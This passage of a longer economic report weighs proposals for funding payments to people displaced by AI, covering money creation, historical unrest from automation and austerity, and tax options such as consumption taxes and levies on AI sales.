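Even if Congress approved the payments, under present law the Treasury would have to tax or borrow to fund them. The Federal Reserve can't lend to it directly and may buy government bonds only from investors and banks in the open market. Congress also limits the total debt, and in 2025 it set the limit at $41.1 trillion. The debt had just passed $39 trillion when Brown wrote in 2026. The remaining room would have covered less than eight months of $1,000 payments, even if the government had borrowed for nothing else.

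Whether borrowing adds to the money supply depends on who buys the bonds:

- If investors pay from their bank accounts, the money moves from them to the households that get checks. The money supply doesn't change, though households may spend the money faster.
- If banks buy the bonds, the households' new deposits add to the money supply.
- If the Federal Reserve then buys the bonds, it pays with newly created reserves, which are the balances that banks hold with it. In the pandemic the Treasury borrowed while the Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of bonds, so the result was close to a money-financed transfer.

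Money and Banking's *A Primer on Helicopter Money* classifies the whole idea as fiscal policy carried out with the central bank's cooperation.

Brown wants Congress to let the Treasury issue its own interest-free money, avoiding both bonds and the Federal Reserve. She cites Congress's constitutional power to coin money and the "greenbacks", paper notes that Abraham Lincoln's government issued in the Civil War. That precedent is less encouraging than she suggests, because prices in the North rose by well over half during the war. Congress could pass such a law, but one still in force caps notes of this kind at $300 million, or about a dollar per American.

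Creating the money would also have a cost. When people deposit their checks, their banks gain reserves, and the Federal Reserve pays banks interest on reserves at close to its main rate. For the government, these reserves are much like debt whose rate changes from month to month. Banks now hold about $3 trillion in reserves, so one year of $1,000 checks would roughly double them. At 3.9 percent, the interest on the added reserves would be about $124 billion a year. After ten years of the same payment, it would be $1.2 trillion a year, more than a third of the checks' own annual cost.

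The Federal Reserve could stop paying interest on bank reserves. Banks with far more reserves than they needed would then lend them at almost any rate above zero, and the Federal Reserve would lose its main way of keeping rates up when inflation was high. It could instead require banks to hold large reserves that earned nothing, but this would amount to a tax on banks and their depositors.

### Social Credit's national dividend

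Brown's argument that the economy needs new debt-free money resembles one from a century ago. The British engineer C. H. Douglas founded the Social Credit movement on the claim that industry never pays out enough income to buy what it makes. Suppose a factory pays $60 to its workers and owners and $40 to suppliers and banks. It must charge at least $100 for its output, but the people it pays directly have only $60. Douglas proposed filling the gap with newly created money, partly through a "national dividend" for every citizen.

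The usual objection is that the suppliers and banks pay the other $40 to their own workers and owners, who can spend it. The same objection applies to Brown's claim that debts can never be repaid because banks create the money for a loan but not for the interest. A bank uses the interest it receives to pay salaries and dividends, and borrowers can earn that money back.

Automation gives the national dividend a better justification than Douglas had, because spending can fall short of output if owners save most of the income that workers lose. But no fixed accounting rule can determine how large that gap is.

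The Canadian province of Alberta elected a Social Credit government in 1935 after the party's leader, William Aberhart, promised every adult $25 a month. The province never paid this monthly dividend. Banking and currency were federal matters, and the national government and the courts blocked most of the laws Aberhart's government passed to take control of credit. Musk's proposal would meet a similar obstacle if the Treasury tried to act without Congress and the central bank.

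### Goods that robots can't multiply

The equation of exchange treats output as one quantity, but robots would increase the supply of some goods far more than others. The blog post *AI Abundance Won't End Inflation, Nor Make Money Meaningless* objects to Musk's formula on these grounds. New money reaches some buyers and markets before others, and changes in relative prices are what matter for the economy.

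Suppose a town spends $80 on 80 machine-made goods and $20 on rent for 20 homes, so each good and each home's rent costs $1. Ten years later, robots make 800 goods, but the town still has 20 homes. The government has increased the money supply tenfold to match the rise in goods, and people still spend a fifth of their money on rent.

| | Start | Ten years later, ten times the money | Ten years later, the same money |
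|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a machine-made good | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Rent for a home | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| Rent, measured in machine-made goods | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, homes become ten times as expensive relative to other goods however much money the government issues. If it issued money to match machine output, the prices of those other goods would stay level while rents rose tenfold. Someone whose check stayed the same could then rent only a tenth of a home. The owners of the homes would get much of the new money, so a land tax would be a natural way to recover it.

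Musalem mentions a related effect, which he traces to the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes more productive and its prices fall, labor and capital often move to industries that improve more slowly. The whole economy may then grow much less than its fastest-improving industry, which is another reason to doubt that impressive robots would bring tenfold growth in total output.

Robots could add housing by constructing taller buildings, and driverless cars could make distant land more useful. Zoning laws would have to allow the construction, and robots still couldn't create more land beside a particular park.

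Status is harder to multiply than machine-made goods. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs people have regardless of others from the desire to feel superior to them. He thought economic growth could satisfy the first but that the second might have no limit. If everyone has a robot chauffeur, people who want to stand out will compete for an original painting or a house with a better view. Musk's prediction that AI will "saturate all human desire" (Singju Post transcript) is plausible for food, transport and medicine. But people who had all the machine-made goods they wanted would have more money left to bid for land and rare objects, so their prices could rise even faster.

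### Prices close to zero

Musk tends to combine several different claims about the end of money. One is that almost everything will be free. A price can reach zero if making one more copy costs nothing and nobody has to go without, which is nearly true of software today. It can't be quite true of a car, because materials and electricity would still cost something, as Diamandis accepts, and a car takes up space.

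Musk's policy would also work against this forecast. If the government issued enough money to stop prices from falling, dollar prices would not approach zero, even though each good would take a smaller share of people's incomes.

The importance of money depends on how much people can have without giving up something else, so very low prices alone would not make it unimportant. In 1960 France replaced every 100 old francs with one new franc, and prices fell by 99 percent overnight. Wages fell by the same proportion, so nobody could afford more than before.

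### What would still need rationing

Musk also argues that money has no purpose once machines do the work, and has called it "a database for labor allocation" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Wages help direct people toward jobs, and that function would shrink if nobody needed to work. But prices also help determine who gets a piece of land and whether a ton of copper goes into a hospital or a yacht. Even with a billion robots, people would still have to decide what the robots should build each year.

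An AI system might make those decisions without prices. The economist Oskar Lange suggested in 1967 that computers could do a market's calculations faster than the market could. Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945 that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that prices are an efficient way to communicate it. Modern AI weakens Hayek's objection because it can process far more information than any planning office could. But people have little reason to ask for less when everything is free, so a planner would still have to guess how much each request mattered. It would also need to make a political choice about which rule to use when people wanted the same thing.

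Even with very capable robots, several things would probably remain scarce:

- land in popular places, because a location is unique
- the time of particular people, such as a favorite singer or a friend
- original works and top positions, whose value depends on others not having them
- energy and computing power, as long as people keep finding new uses for them

A society can ration these scarce goods without money, by lottery, by waiting list or by giving everyone an equal share. If people may trade their shares, something like money tends to return. In Iain M. Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), from Musk's favorite series of novels, so many people want to attend a concert that they start trading favors for tickets, and a character remarks that they have reinvented money.

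Musk describes his fortune as "some percentage ownership in companies that I built", according to Rogelberg. If money became useless, those shares could still give their owners control of the robots. The investor Vinod Khosla, who shares much of Musk's optimism, replied that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", Lichtenberg reports.

### Energy as the currency

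Musk told Diamandis in January that "the future currency will essentially just be wattage". If so, money would still matter. People would need a currency only because energy was still scarce enough to budget, and a person with more energy could get more done.

A watt measures how fast someone uses energy, so a currency for spending would have to count units of energy such as kilowatt-hours. The value of a kilowatt-hour varies by time and place because storing and moving energy costs money. Solar power at noon in a desert is worth much less than power in a city after dark. A price based on energy would also be a poor guide to anything whose value comes from something else, such as a song, which takes about as much energy to play as random noise of the same length.

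Musk's plans for the energy supply create another problem. He estimates that people use about 1 percent of the energy they could use on Earth. He would like to capture a millionth of the sun's output, which he says is more than a thousand times what Earth could ever produce. Together these figures imply at least a 100,000-fold increase in energy use. By his own price formula, a currency that grew this much would lose nearly all its value unless output grew just as fast. Output would keep pace if energy were the only limit on production, but that would require practically unlimited land, metal and time.

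The American Technocracy movement planned an energy currency in the 1930s. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run the economy and abolish what the movement called the price system. The *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), its main textbook, describes "energy certificates" that would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers would add up the energy available over a fixed period and set aside what industry and public services needed.
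2. They would divide the rest equally among all adults and issue certificates in each person's name.
3. The price of a good would be the energy it took to make and deliver it.
4. Certificates would be canceled when people spent them, and any left over would expire at the end of the period.

If ten people shared 1,000 units, each would receive 100. Someone who bought a coat for 20 would have 80 left, but could not lend them, give them away or save them for old age. These rules were meant to stop anyone getting rich, and they make the certificates more like a ration book than a currency.

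Musk has not said how people would get their energy money. If it belonged to whoever produced the energy, the owners of the largest solar plants would be the richest people in the world, and everyone else would still need an income. Giving everyone equal energy certificates would solve that problem but require much more central control. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman was a leading figure in the Technocracy movement in Canada and later in the country's Social Credit Party. Haldeman died when Musk was a small child, and the family connection is not evidence that Musk took the ideas from him.

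### A more modest claim about money

Musk could answer many of these objections by claiming only that robots might make food, transport and medical care cheap enough for people to treat them like tap water. Tap water has a price in most American cities, and farmers in dry regions fight over water, but few people think about the cost before they drink a glass. Prices would remain, and money would still determine who got the house by the sea, but a person without much of it could live well, which would be a great improvement.

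Money would probably take longer to stop mattering than Musk predicts. Americans already produce more than ten times as much per person as they did in 1870, and most of them still worry about money. Another tenfold increase by 2036 would not obviously change that. Musk guesses that an economy a thousand times larger than today's would satisfy every want people can think of. At the tenfold growth per decade he forecasts, reaching that size would take 30 years, so money would stop mattering closer to 2056. Someone who lost an office job in 2027 would need an income for most of that time.

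## Whether cash payments prevent unrest

Past evidence suggests that cash payments would help prevent unrest. Labor-saving machines and deep spending cuts have both led to disorder, and pandemic aid seems to have calmed some protests. But nobody has tested whether cash would work for people whom machines have permanently replaced. Someone who loses a job to AI may also lose a profession, a daily routine and the respect that came with the work, and a government check can replace only the salary.

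### Lost income and lost standing

Diamandis and Yang both treat income as a way to avoid unrest. Yang said on Moonshots that he would tell a billionaire that funding a local basic income would help "keep America from utterly disintegrating" and that the donor's children would not need armed guards.

Musk expects unrest even if people have a high income. He blames the speed of change, and Fortune reports that he also warned of a deeper crisis of meaning. If he is right, the checks he proposes would prevent hunger but might not prevent unrest, because even larger checks would not slow the change or give people a purpose.

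Hunger is a serious danger even if it doesn't lead to unrest. In a Federal Reserve survey that Fortune cites, only 55 percent of American adults had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings.

However, people may fight automation even when they are well paid. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ended a three-day strike after employers offered them a 62 percent raise over six years, but their union went on negotiating for three months, largely over automation. The dockworkers were partly protecting their future wages, so this doesn't prove that they cared about the work for its own sake.

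Equitable Growth's *Research-based perspectives on the connection between economic policy and rising support*, a collection of work on authoritarian populism, reports that fear of losing status shapes political behavior more than actual loss does. That research is mainly about voting, not riots. If the same holds for unrest, a check that arrives after a layoff comes too late to calm people who fear they will be next. A law that promised support in advance might do more if people believed the promise.

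### The threshing machine riots of 1830

The best historical evidence that automation can cause unrest comes from rural England. Farm laborers there earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which means beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began to riot. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on machines. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death.

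*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without.

This difference could be misleading, for example if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and, from 1830 to 1832, more riots. These parishes had not been more violent than others before the machines spread. This is strong evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

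The size of the effect is less certain. The soil-based estimate is about 6.5 riots for each additional recorded machine, but the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Missing records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records include about one in nine machines everywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

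Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. That difference of about two percentage points was associated with twice the risk of a riot, so a government that waits for very high unemployment may act too late to prevent unrest.

Access to other jobs seems to have reduced the anger. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for it. It also doesn't show that cash would have worked equally well, since a new job restores a person's standing as well as their income.

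England already had a system of poor relief, which was under strain by 1830, but Caprettini and Voth's study does not test whether more generous relief prevented riots. Voth told the American Economic Association that governments need welfare systems to support people who lose from new technology, and that unrest becomes much more likely without them. This is a sensible inference from the riots, but he and Caprettini did not measure it.

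The comparison with AI depends on how fast jobs disappear. Threshing machines destroyed the main winter work of a whole class of people within a few decades and created little new work for them. Later technologies, such as the office computer, mostly displaced smaller groups more gradually. If Musk's forecast of three to seven years is right, AI would be more like the threshing machine.

### What happens when governments cut support

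In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied public spending and disorder in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when spending rose, 2.7 in years when the government cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 in years when it cut spending by at least 5 percent. Tax increases made little difference.

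A recession can lead to both spending cuts and protests, so these averages don't prove that the cuts caused the unrest. Governments tend to copy their neighbors, so Ponticelli and Voth tried to isolate the effect of the cuts by predicting each country's spending from what nearby countries had done the year before, leaving out neighbors that had unrest of their own. With this method, an additional cut of 2.5 percent of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people.

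This is fairly good evidence of a causal effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The estimate is about ten times the one from the simple correlation, and neighboring countries also share trade and financial crises, which can cause unrest in other ways.

The study examines cuts to support, and people often react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, so it can't show that a new payment would calm a country that never had one. It does suggest that ending emergency checks suddenly would be dangerous. The tax result is mildly encouraging for funding a universal income through taxes, though few of the tax increases studied were as large as that would require.

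Ponticelli and Voth also looked at the timing of protests against two large austerity plans. In Italy in 1994, most protests took place in October and November, although the cuts were not due until the following year. In France in 1995, strikes and protests broke out right after the prime minister presented his plan to parliament. In both countries, people feared losing income. A believable promise of money can address that fear, though it can't give people a sense of purpose.

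### Aid and protest in the pandemic

The closest test of payments like those Musk proposes came in 2020, when governments closed workplaces and paid people who could not work. *Resisting Lockdown* (Wood, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2022) compared weekly counts of pandemic-related protests and riots across 151 countries, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same week.

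Closing all but essential workplaces was associated with 57 percent more protests and riots than leaving them open. Economic support, which included income payments and debt relief, had no clear effect by itself in the main analysis, but it weakened the link between closures and unrest. Where support was most generous, closures did not lead to a noticeable increase in unrest.

This is what one would expect if aid calms people who have lost their income and does little for others. However, the result became statistically insignificant in one alternative model. Governments also chose when to raise support and may have taken other steps to calm people at the same time, so the study does not firmly establish a cause. Debt relief seemed to weaken the effect of closures more than income payments did. Yang's middle manager, for example, might worry less about a smaller income if the bank suspended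 the mortgage payments.

The American evidence on cash is limited. Iacoella, Justino and Martorano (2024), in *Lockdown and Unrest*, compared US counties week by week and found that stricter pandemic rules led to more protests, but only in counties that were already very unequal. To check that protests were not influencing the rules, they predicted each state's rules from those of nearby states and got similar results. Worsening economic conditions in the most unequal counties explained much of the effect.

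This evidence reasonably suggests that strict rules caused protests in those places, but Iacoella and colleagues did not measure the effect of the stimulus checks. The checks followed the same national rules everywhere, so comparing counties would reveal little about their effect. The study does show that federal aid did not prevent protests in the places with the worst economic damage. The aid may have been too small, or the protesters may have wanted something aid could not provide, such as permission to reopen a business.

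*The forces behind social unrest* (Lackner, Sunde and Winter-Ebmer, 2025) comes closer to separating the roles of money and emotion in unrest. It combines a large Gallup survey with weekly counts of protests in each state from February to August 2020. People who lost their jobs were more likely to report feelings such as anger, worry and loneliness, and to think the economy was doing badly. Increases in emotional distress were associated with more protests, especially in states with high unemployment and close elections, but gloomier views of the economy were not.

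Cash might still help if losing a salary causes much of the distress. The American trials of single payments found no improvement in people's state of mind, while the Kenyan villagers who received continuing payments reported less depression. A dependable monthly income therefore seems more likely to keep people calm than an occasional check.

Cash payments cannot settle grievances that are not about money. The largest American protests of 2020 followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May. By then the government had sent most of the first round of checks and was adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits.

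### Public hostility in 2026

American voters showed strong opposition to the AI industry in November 2026, but they were voting on data centers rather than jobs. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Cash payments could cover higher electricity bills, but they would not replace the water or reduce the pollution.

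These were peaceful votes about local costs, so they are weak evidence of what displaced workers would do. Yang expects a wider revolt. He told Moonshots that half of Americans call themselves independents and that only about 3 in 10 approve of either main party. Those figures measure frustration with the parties, which has many causes besides AI. Unemployment is 4.0 percent, so there has not yet been mass displacement to show how people would react.

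The gains from layoffs are already visible, though. Block's share price rose 24 percent after its layoffs, according to the same episode. The threshing machines likewise raised landowners' profits while laborers lost their winter wages. A flat payment would not change that contrast, but a public share in the companies would at least give the people who lost their jobs part of the gain.

### Whether payments buy acquiescence

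Some critics worry that payments would be too effective at preventing unrest. People might accept a monthly check and stop objecting while a few owners took control of the economy. Workers have power because their employers need them and they can strike. Someone who lives on a check has no work to withhold, and whoever provides the check can threaten to stop paying.

Diamandis's co-host Dave Blundin raised a related problem when he told Yang that, for the first time in history, the rich people who might fund an income also control the media, including AI systems that can shape what people hear. Yang's plan for local gifts is especially open to this objection, because he would pitch them to billionaires as protection against disorder. A town that depended on gifts from an AI company's founder might hesitate to vote against that company's data center.

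The critics have some historical support. Political reform followed the riots of 1830, and in 1832 Parliament extended the vote to more men. If landowners had paid the laborers enough to keep them quiet, reform might have come later. But leaving people without an income in the hope that they will win political rights is a cruel strategy, and the laborers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832.

Supporters of a basic income reply that financial security makes it easier to organize, because people can attend a meeting or join a strike without worrying about the rent. The theory behind the study by Wood and colleagues, who argue that closing workplaces causes unrest partly because people have more time and less to lose by protesting, gives this some support. Displaced workers with a permanent income would have plenty of time to protest and enough money to do so.

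People may need more than time and money to protest. In *Do pandemics lead to rebellion?*, an earlier version of their study of 3,142 counties, Iacoella, Martorano and Justino (2022) found that strict pandemic rules led to more protests in unequal counties with many labor organizations, but had no clear effect in unequal counties with few. The pattern was the same for civic and religious groups. People who lose their jobs also lose their coworkers and often their union, and payments to individuals do not replace either.

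The terms of the payment probably matter more than whether people receive one. If the law guarantees the same income to everyone, no official can punish a protester by stopping it. A donor who can withdraw a gift has much more power over the people who depend on it.

A trial could test both sides of this argument. Researchers would randomly assign some towns to receive payments guaranteed for ten years and others to receive the same amount from a funder who could end the payments at any time. A comparison group would receive nothing. The researchers would track voting, attendance at public meetings, membership of unions and other groups, and people's willingness to criticize the funder.

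If payments make people more compliant, recipients should organize less than people in the comparison towns, and those with the insecure payment should be the most reluctant to criticize the funder. If security helps people organize, those with the ten-year guarantee should be the most active, including against the funder. Counting protests would not be enough to tell which is true, because people stay home both when they are content and when they are intimidated. Yang's local gifts would be a good opportunity for such a trial if a donor would fund research into whether people felt free to oppose that donor.

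## How large a permanent income could be financed

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about 11 percent of GDP. The United States could finance that from ordinary taxes if voters accepted a total tax burden slightly above the average for rich countries. Taxes on AI profits probably could not cover it at today's rates, however capable AI became. The $3,000 a month that Diamandis suggests would cost about 33 percent of GDP if every adult received it, more than American governments now collect in all taxes. Newly issued money could add to these sums only while output was growing quickly.

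### How much AI income a payment needs

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how capable AI must become before the public's share of its earnings can pay for a given transfer. The benchmark is 11 percent of GDP, or $12,000 a year for each adult. The threshold is a multiple of the productivity of today's automation, counting only the tasks that machines can do. The calculation starts from three quantities:

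1. Automated work earns income for the owners of the machines. With Nayebi's figures, this starts at about 14 percent of GDP.
2. Computing, energy, safety and other running costs take 60 percent of that income.
3. The public receives 14.5 percent of the rest. This is the effective rate of federal corporate tax, which is lower than the official 21 percent because companies claim deductions.

Together they give the revenue available for payments:

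revenue as a share of GDP = public share × (1 − cost share) × AI income as a share of GDP

At the start this is 0.145 × 0.4 × 14 percent, or 0.8 percent of GDP. To pay for the benchmark, AI income's share of GDP would have to rise to about 13.5 times its starting level. In the model this share grows faster than capability, so a 5.6-fold increase in capability is enough.

If the public share rises to one third, the same AI income brings in 1.9 percent of GDP at the start and has to grow only 5.9-fold. The capability threshold falls to 3.2. Further increases in the public share help less. Even if the public received all AI income after costs, the threshold would fall only to about 1.6.

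### Smaller and larger payments

Nayebi also gives a formula for other payments, where *b* is the cost as a percentage of GDP:

threshold for *b* = threshold for 11 percent × (*b* ÷ 11)^0.66

The exponent is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. For a payment of 5 percent of GDP, (5 ÷ 11)^0.66 is 0.59, so the threshold falls from 5.6 to 3.3 at the current public share, and from 3.2 to 1.9 if that share is one third. The table's figures for 33 percent of GDP are extrapolated, because Nayebi does not apply the formula to a payment that large. The table also shows how much AI income each payment would require.

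| Payment, share of GDP | Yearly payment per adult | Public share of AI income | Capability threshold | AI income needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | about $5,500 | 14.5 percent | 3.3 | 86 percent |
| 5 percent | about $5,500 | one third | 1.9 | 38 percent |
| 11 percent | $12,000 | 14.5 percent | 5.6 | 190 percent |
| 11 percent | $12,000 | one third | 3.2 | 83 percent |
| 33 percent | $36,000 | 14.5 percent | 11.6 | about 570 percent |
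| 33 percent | $36,000 | one third | 6.6 | 250 percent |

AI income cannot exceed 100 percent of GDP, so three of these thresholds are impossible, including the headline figure of 5.6. Even if AI income made up all of GDP, the public would collect at most 5.8 percent of GDP at the current share and 13.2 percent at a share of one third. Nayebi's formula does not account for this limit because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed however capable AI becomes.

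Another flaw in the equation for output is that, if the amounts of capital and labor stay the same, greater capability raises the machine owners' share of income but lowers total output. The thresholds therefore reflect how much income has moved from workers to owners more than how productive AI has become.

These flaws don't affect the revenue equation, which is the more useful part of the model. The equation implies that better AI can't make up for a low public share. Nayebi compares several countries, using their corporate tax rates as a rough measure of the public share. Of those rates, only Japan's, at about 30 percent, could ever raise 11 percent of GDP. Sweden's 20.6 percent could raise at most 8.2 percent.

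With a one-third public share, AI income could fund the $12,000 payment only once it reached 83 percent of GDP, leaving 17 percent for wages. By then, most workers would have lost far more in wages than the payment would replace. A $36,000 payment would require a public share of more than four fifths of AI income after costs, even if AI income made up all of GDP.

Cheaper computing would allow a much larger permanent income. Nayebi bases the 60 percent cost share on outside estimates of OpenAI's finances, and costs could fall as the industry matures. If the cost share fell to 20 percent, a one-third public share could raise up to 26 percent of GDP.

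### Why public ownership does not replace taxes

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates automation in an economy made up of 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one of them is a receipt for another, so the government cannot pay an income without a source for the money. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over office work. Households earn different returns on their savings, which concentrates wealth at the top much as it does in real countries.

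In one experiment, Wossnig compares governments with different taxes and forms of ownership. A government with a 30 percent income tax can pay a universal income and still run surpluses, which it invests in company shares. Two other governments promise a universal income with an income tax of only 15 percent. One relies on state ownership and the other on a citizens' fund that pays dividends, but both run deficits every year and end with very large debts.

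The debts grow because the government pays 2 percent interest on them. At that rate a debt doubles every 35 years even if the government borrows only to pay the interest, and if the economy grows more slowly than 2 percent, the debt grows faster than the economy. Owning the machines helps only if their dividends cover the gap between spending and taxes.

This is a fair warning about a public wealth fund or universal basic capital that starts small. But Wossnig paired both ownership schemes with the lower tax rate, so the result doesn't show that public ownership is a bad idea. Combining a fund with the 30 percent tax would have been a better test.

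### Countries that import AI

When a country is home to the owners of AI, as the United States is, the profits stay there, and the main problem is that a few people receive them. The government can tax those people's wealth, dividends and capital gains. A country that buys its AI from abroad has to tax the money before it leaves.

Suppose the British branch of an American AI company earns £100 from its customers. It spends £75 on servers and staff and pays its parent company a £25 license fee for the model. The fee counts as a cost, so the branch has no profit and owes no corporate tax. A 10 percent levy on its sales would collect £10.

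In Wossnig's simulation, the fees amount to about 13 percent of the importing country's output every year. The foreign owner uses the money to buy local companies. The table shows what different taxes raise once automation is well advanced.

| Tax in the importing country | Revenue, share of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 percent | 69 percent |
| 15 percent on income from robots | 1.5 percent | 64 percent |
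| 10 percent levy on AI sales | 3.7 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 percent on license fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 percent | 40 percent |
| Robot tax and sales levy together | 5.2 percent | 48 percent |

The robot tax raises the least because the simulation assumes that anyone can build similar robots, so competition keeps profits from robots low. If robots also depend on a foreign company's software, the license fees roughly double, and the robot tax still does not cover them.

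Even the combined taxes raise less than half of what an 11 percent payment would cost. An importing country could use them to help fund an income, but most of the money would have to come from its ordinary taxes.

Revenue from a levy on local sales falls if the company records those sales in another country, though not if it only moves its servers abroad. When Wossnig allows for this at a high combined tax rate, revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The importing country therefore needs strict rules about where a sale takes place, and it needs to withstand pressure from the owner's government. According to Wossnig, Canada repealed its digital services tax and India dropped a similar levy under American pressure. The 30 percent tax on license fees is also higher than most tax treaties allow.

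A country that loses AI profits abroad may look more equal, because the richest people live elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues find the same effect in their model and point out that it comes with lower national income. Poor countries would have the least to tax, because their residents would spend little on AI.

### What both models assume

Both models depend on AI earning large profits for a long time. Wossnig sets these profits at a quarter of the value of office work, although the leading AI companies were still losing money. AI profits could reach a quarter of output if the companies' pricing power grew as the economy automated, and nearly half if AI businesses also displaced ordinary ones.

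Both also assume that machines and people mostly complement each other. Nayebi uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.66, and Wossnig uses 0.6 between workers and the machines they work with. In a test of eight of the simulation's assumptions, this elasticity accounted for nearly all the variation in the government's finances. Economists have estimated it from past data, and advanced AI might change it.

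Neither model predicts how fast automation will proceed. Nayebi fixes the share of tasks that machines can do at 42 percent and allows no new kinds of work, while Wossnig assumes a schedule that ends with almost everything automated. The simulation also has no recessions and leaves out most of what people gain from cheaper goods. Wossnig advises readers to trust the ranking of the taxes more than the amounts, which seems right for both models.

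### Which taxes could pay for it

Automation weakens the taxes that governments rely on most. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the most a wage tax can raise falls as labor's share of income falls. If people work about 0.5 percent less for each 1 percent cut in what they keep after tax, the paper's formula puts the maximum at 46 percent of output when wages are 60 percent of income, and 18 percent when wages are 20 percent. Payroll tax revenue also shrinks, because a company stops paying the tax for a worker it replaces (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

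| Source | What the government taxes | How easily the money escapes | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits | Sales minus costs | Easily, through license fees and subsidiaries abroad | Once AI companies make a profit |
| Capital gains | The rise in an asset's value, usually when the owner sells | Owners can delay selling or move abroad | Possibly before profits arrive, but little in a crash |
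| Consumption | What households buy | With difficulty, because buyers stay where they are | At once |
| Automated labor | AI use, AI sales or robots | Robots and local sales are hard to move, but companies can redefine units of AI use | Early, though a tax on AI software may fade |

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI replaces workers. A consumption tax at a constant rate falls on both wages and existing wealth. With a 25 percent tax, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, as if the government had first taken 20 percent of the money. The rate is the same whether the person spends this year or in ten years, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. A tax on the ordinary return from investment does discourage saving, and it could slow the building of the machines that are expected to make everyone richer.

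They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent would replace all present US taxes, because those taxes raise about 25 percent of GDP and consumption is two thirds of income. By the same arithmetic, keeping the present taxes and adding a universal payment of 11 percent of GDP would require a new consumption tax of 16.5 percent, and a payment of 33 percent of GDP would require a tax of 49.5 percent.

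The smaller tax is within the range that European countries charge on most goods. It would raise prices, so the $12,000 would buy what about $10,300 buys now. Anyone who spends less than the average would still gain, because everyone receives the same payment but pays tax in proportion to their spending. The tax would also limit spending by better-off people, which Widerquist considers necessary to prevent inflation. The larger payment would bring total taxes to 58 percent of GDP, well above what any rich country collects. Much of that money would go back to the people who paid it, but the tax rate would give them a strong reason to avoid the tax through unreported purchases.

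A consumption tax would take a smaller share of income from AI billionaires than from other people in any one year, because rich people spend a small part of their income. Governments can reduce this problem by also taxing what economists call rents, which are profits above the normal return needed to persuade someone to invest. A tax on rents doesn't discourage investment, because the project would have gone ahead for less. In practice, though, a tax office can't easily tell whether a huge profit came from monopoly power or was the reward for a risky bet.

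A tax on automated labor could start before AI companies made any profit. The paper *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens on the grounds that such a tax follows actual use, that governments can audit it, and that it does little to discourage innovation. According to Wossnig, the writer Dave Friedman objects that AI companies decide what counts as a token. He adds that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token that was tiny one year could exceed the price the next. A tax set as a percentage of sales avoids both problems.

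Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to consumers' use of AI and exempt businesses. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would owe no token tax, and its customers would pay tax on the final product. This design suits a tax meant to raise money rather than slow layoffs.

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 percent of national income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Even a 100 percent tax on that income would pay for less than half of the $12,000 payment. Another idea in their survey is to auction permits for building robots and computing hardware. The government would collect the money before the machines earned anything, so owners would have less to hide later.

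Growiec and colleagues put more weight than Korinek and Lockwood on taxing or sharing capital, because they look further ahead, to an economy where hardware earns nearly all income. The two positions are largely compatible as policies for successive periods, since Korinek and Lockwood also expect consumption taxes to fail if AI systems eventually use most of what the economy produces for their own purposes. They would then tax the capital of those systems at about 4 percent a year. If that capital were worth three times annual output, the tax would raise 12 percent of GDP, about enough for the $12,000 payment.

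### If competition takes the profits

AI companies may never earn the profits that these plans would tax. In Wossnig's account, Chinese developers already release their strongest models for anyone to use, which makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. People would then benefit from AI through cheaper services, and a tax on profits would raise almost nothing.

Suppose an AI service costs $40 to provide and sells for $100. A one-third tax on the $60 profit raises $20. If competitors push the price down to $45, the profit is $5 and the tax raises less than $2, while the customer saves $55. A broad consumption tax would still collect the same amount from this customer, provided they spend the $55 on something else.

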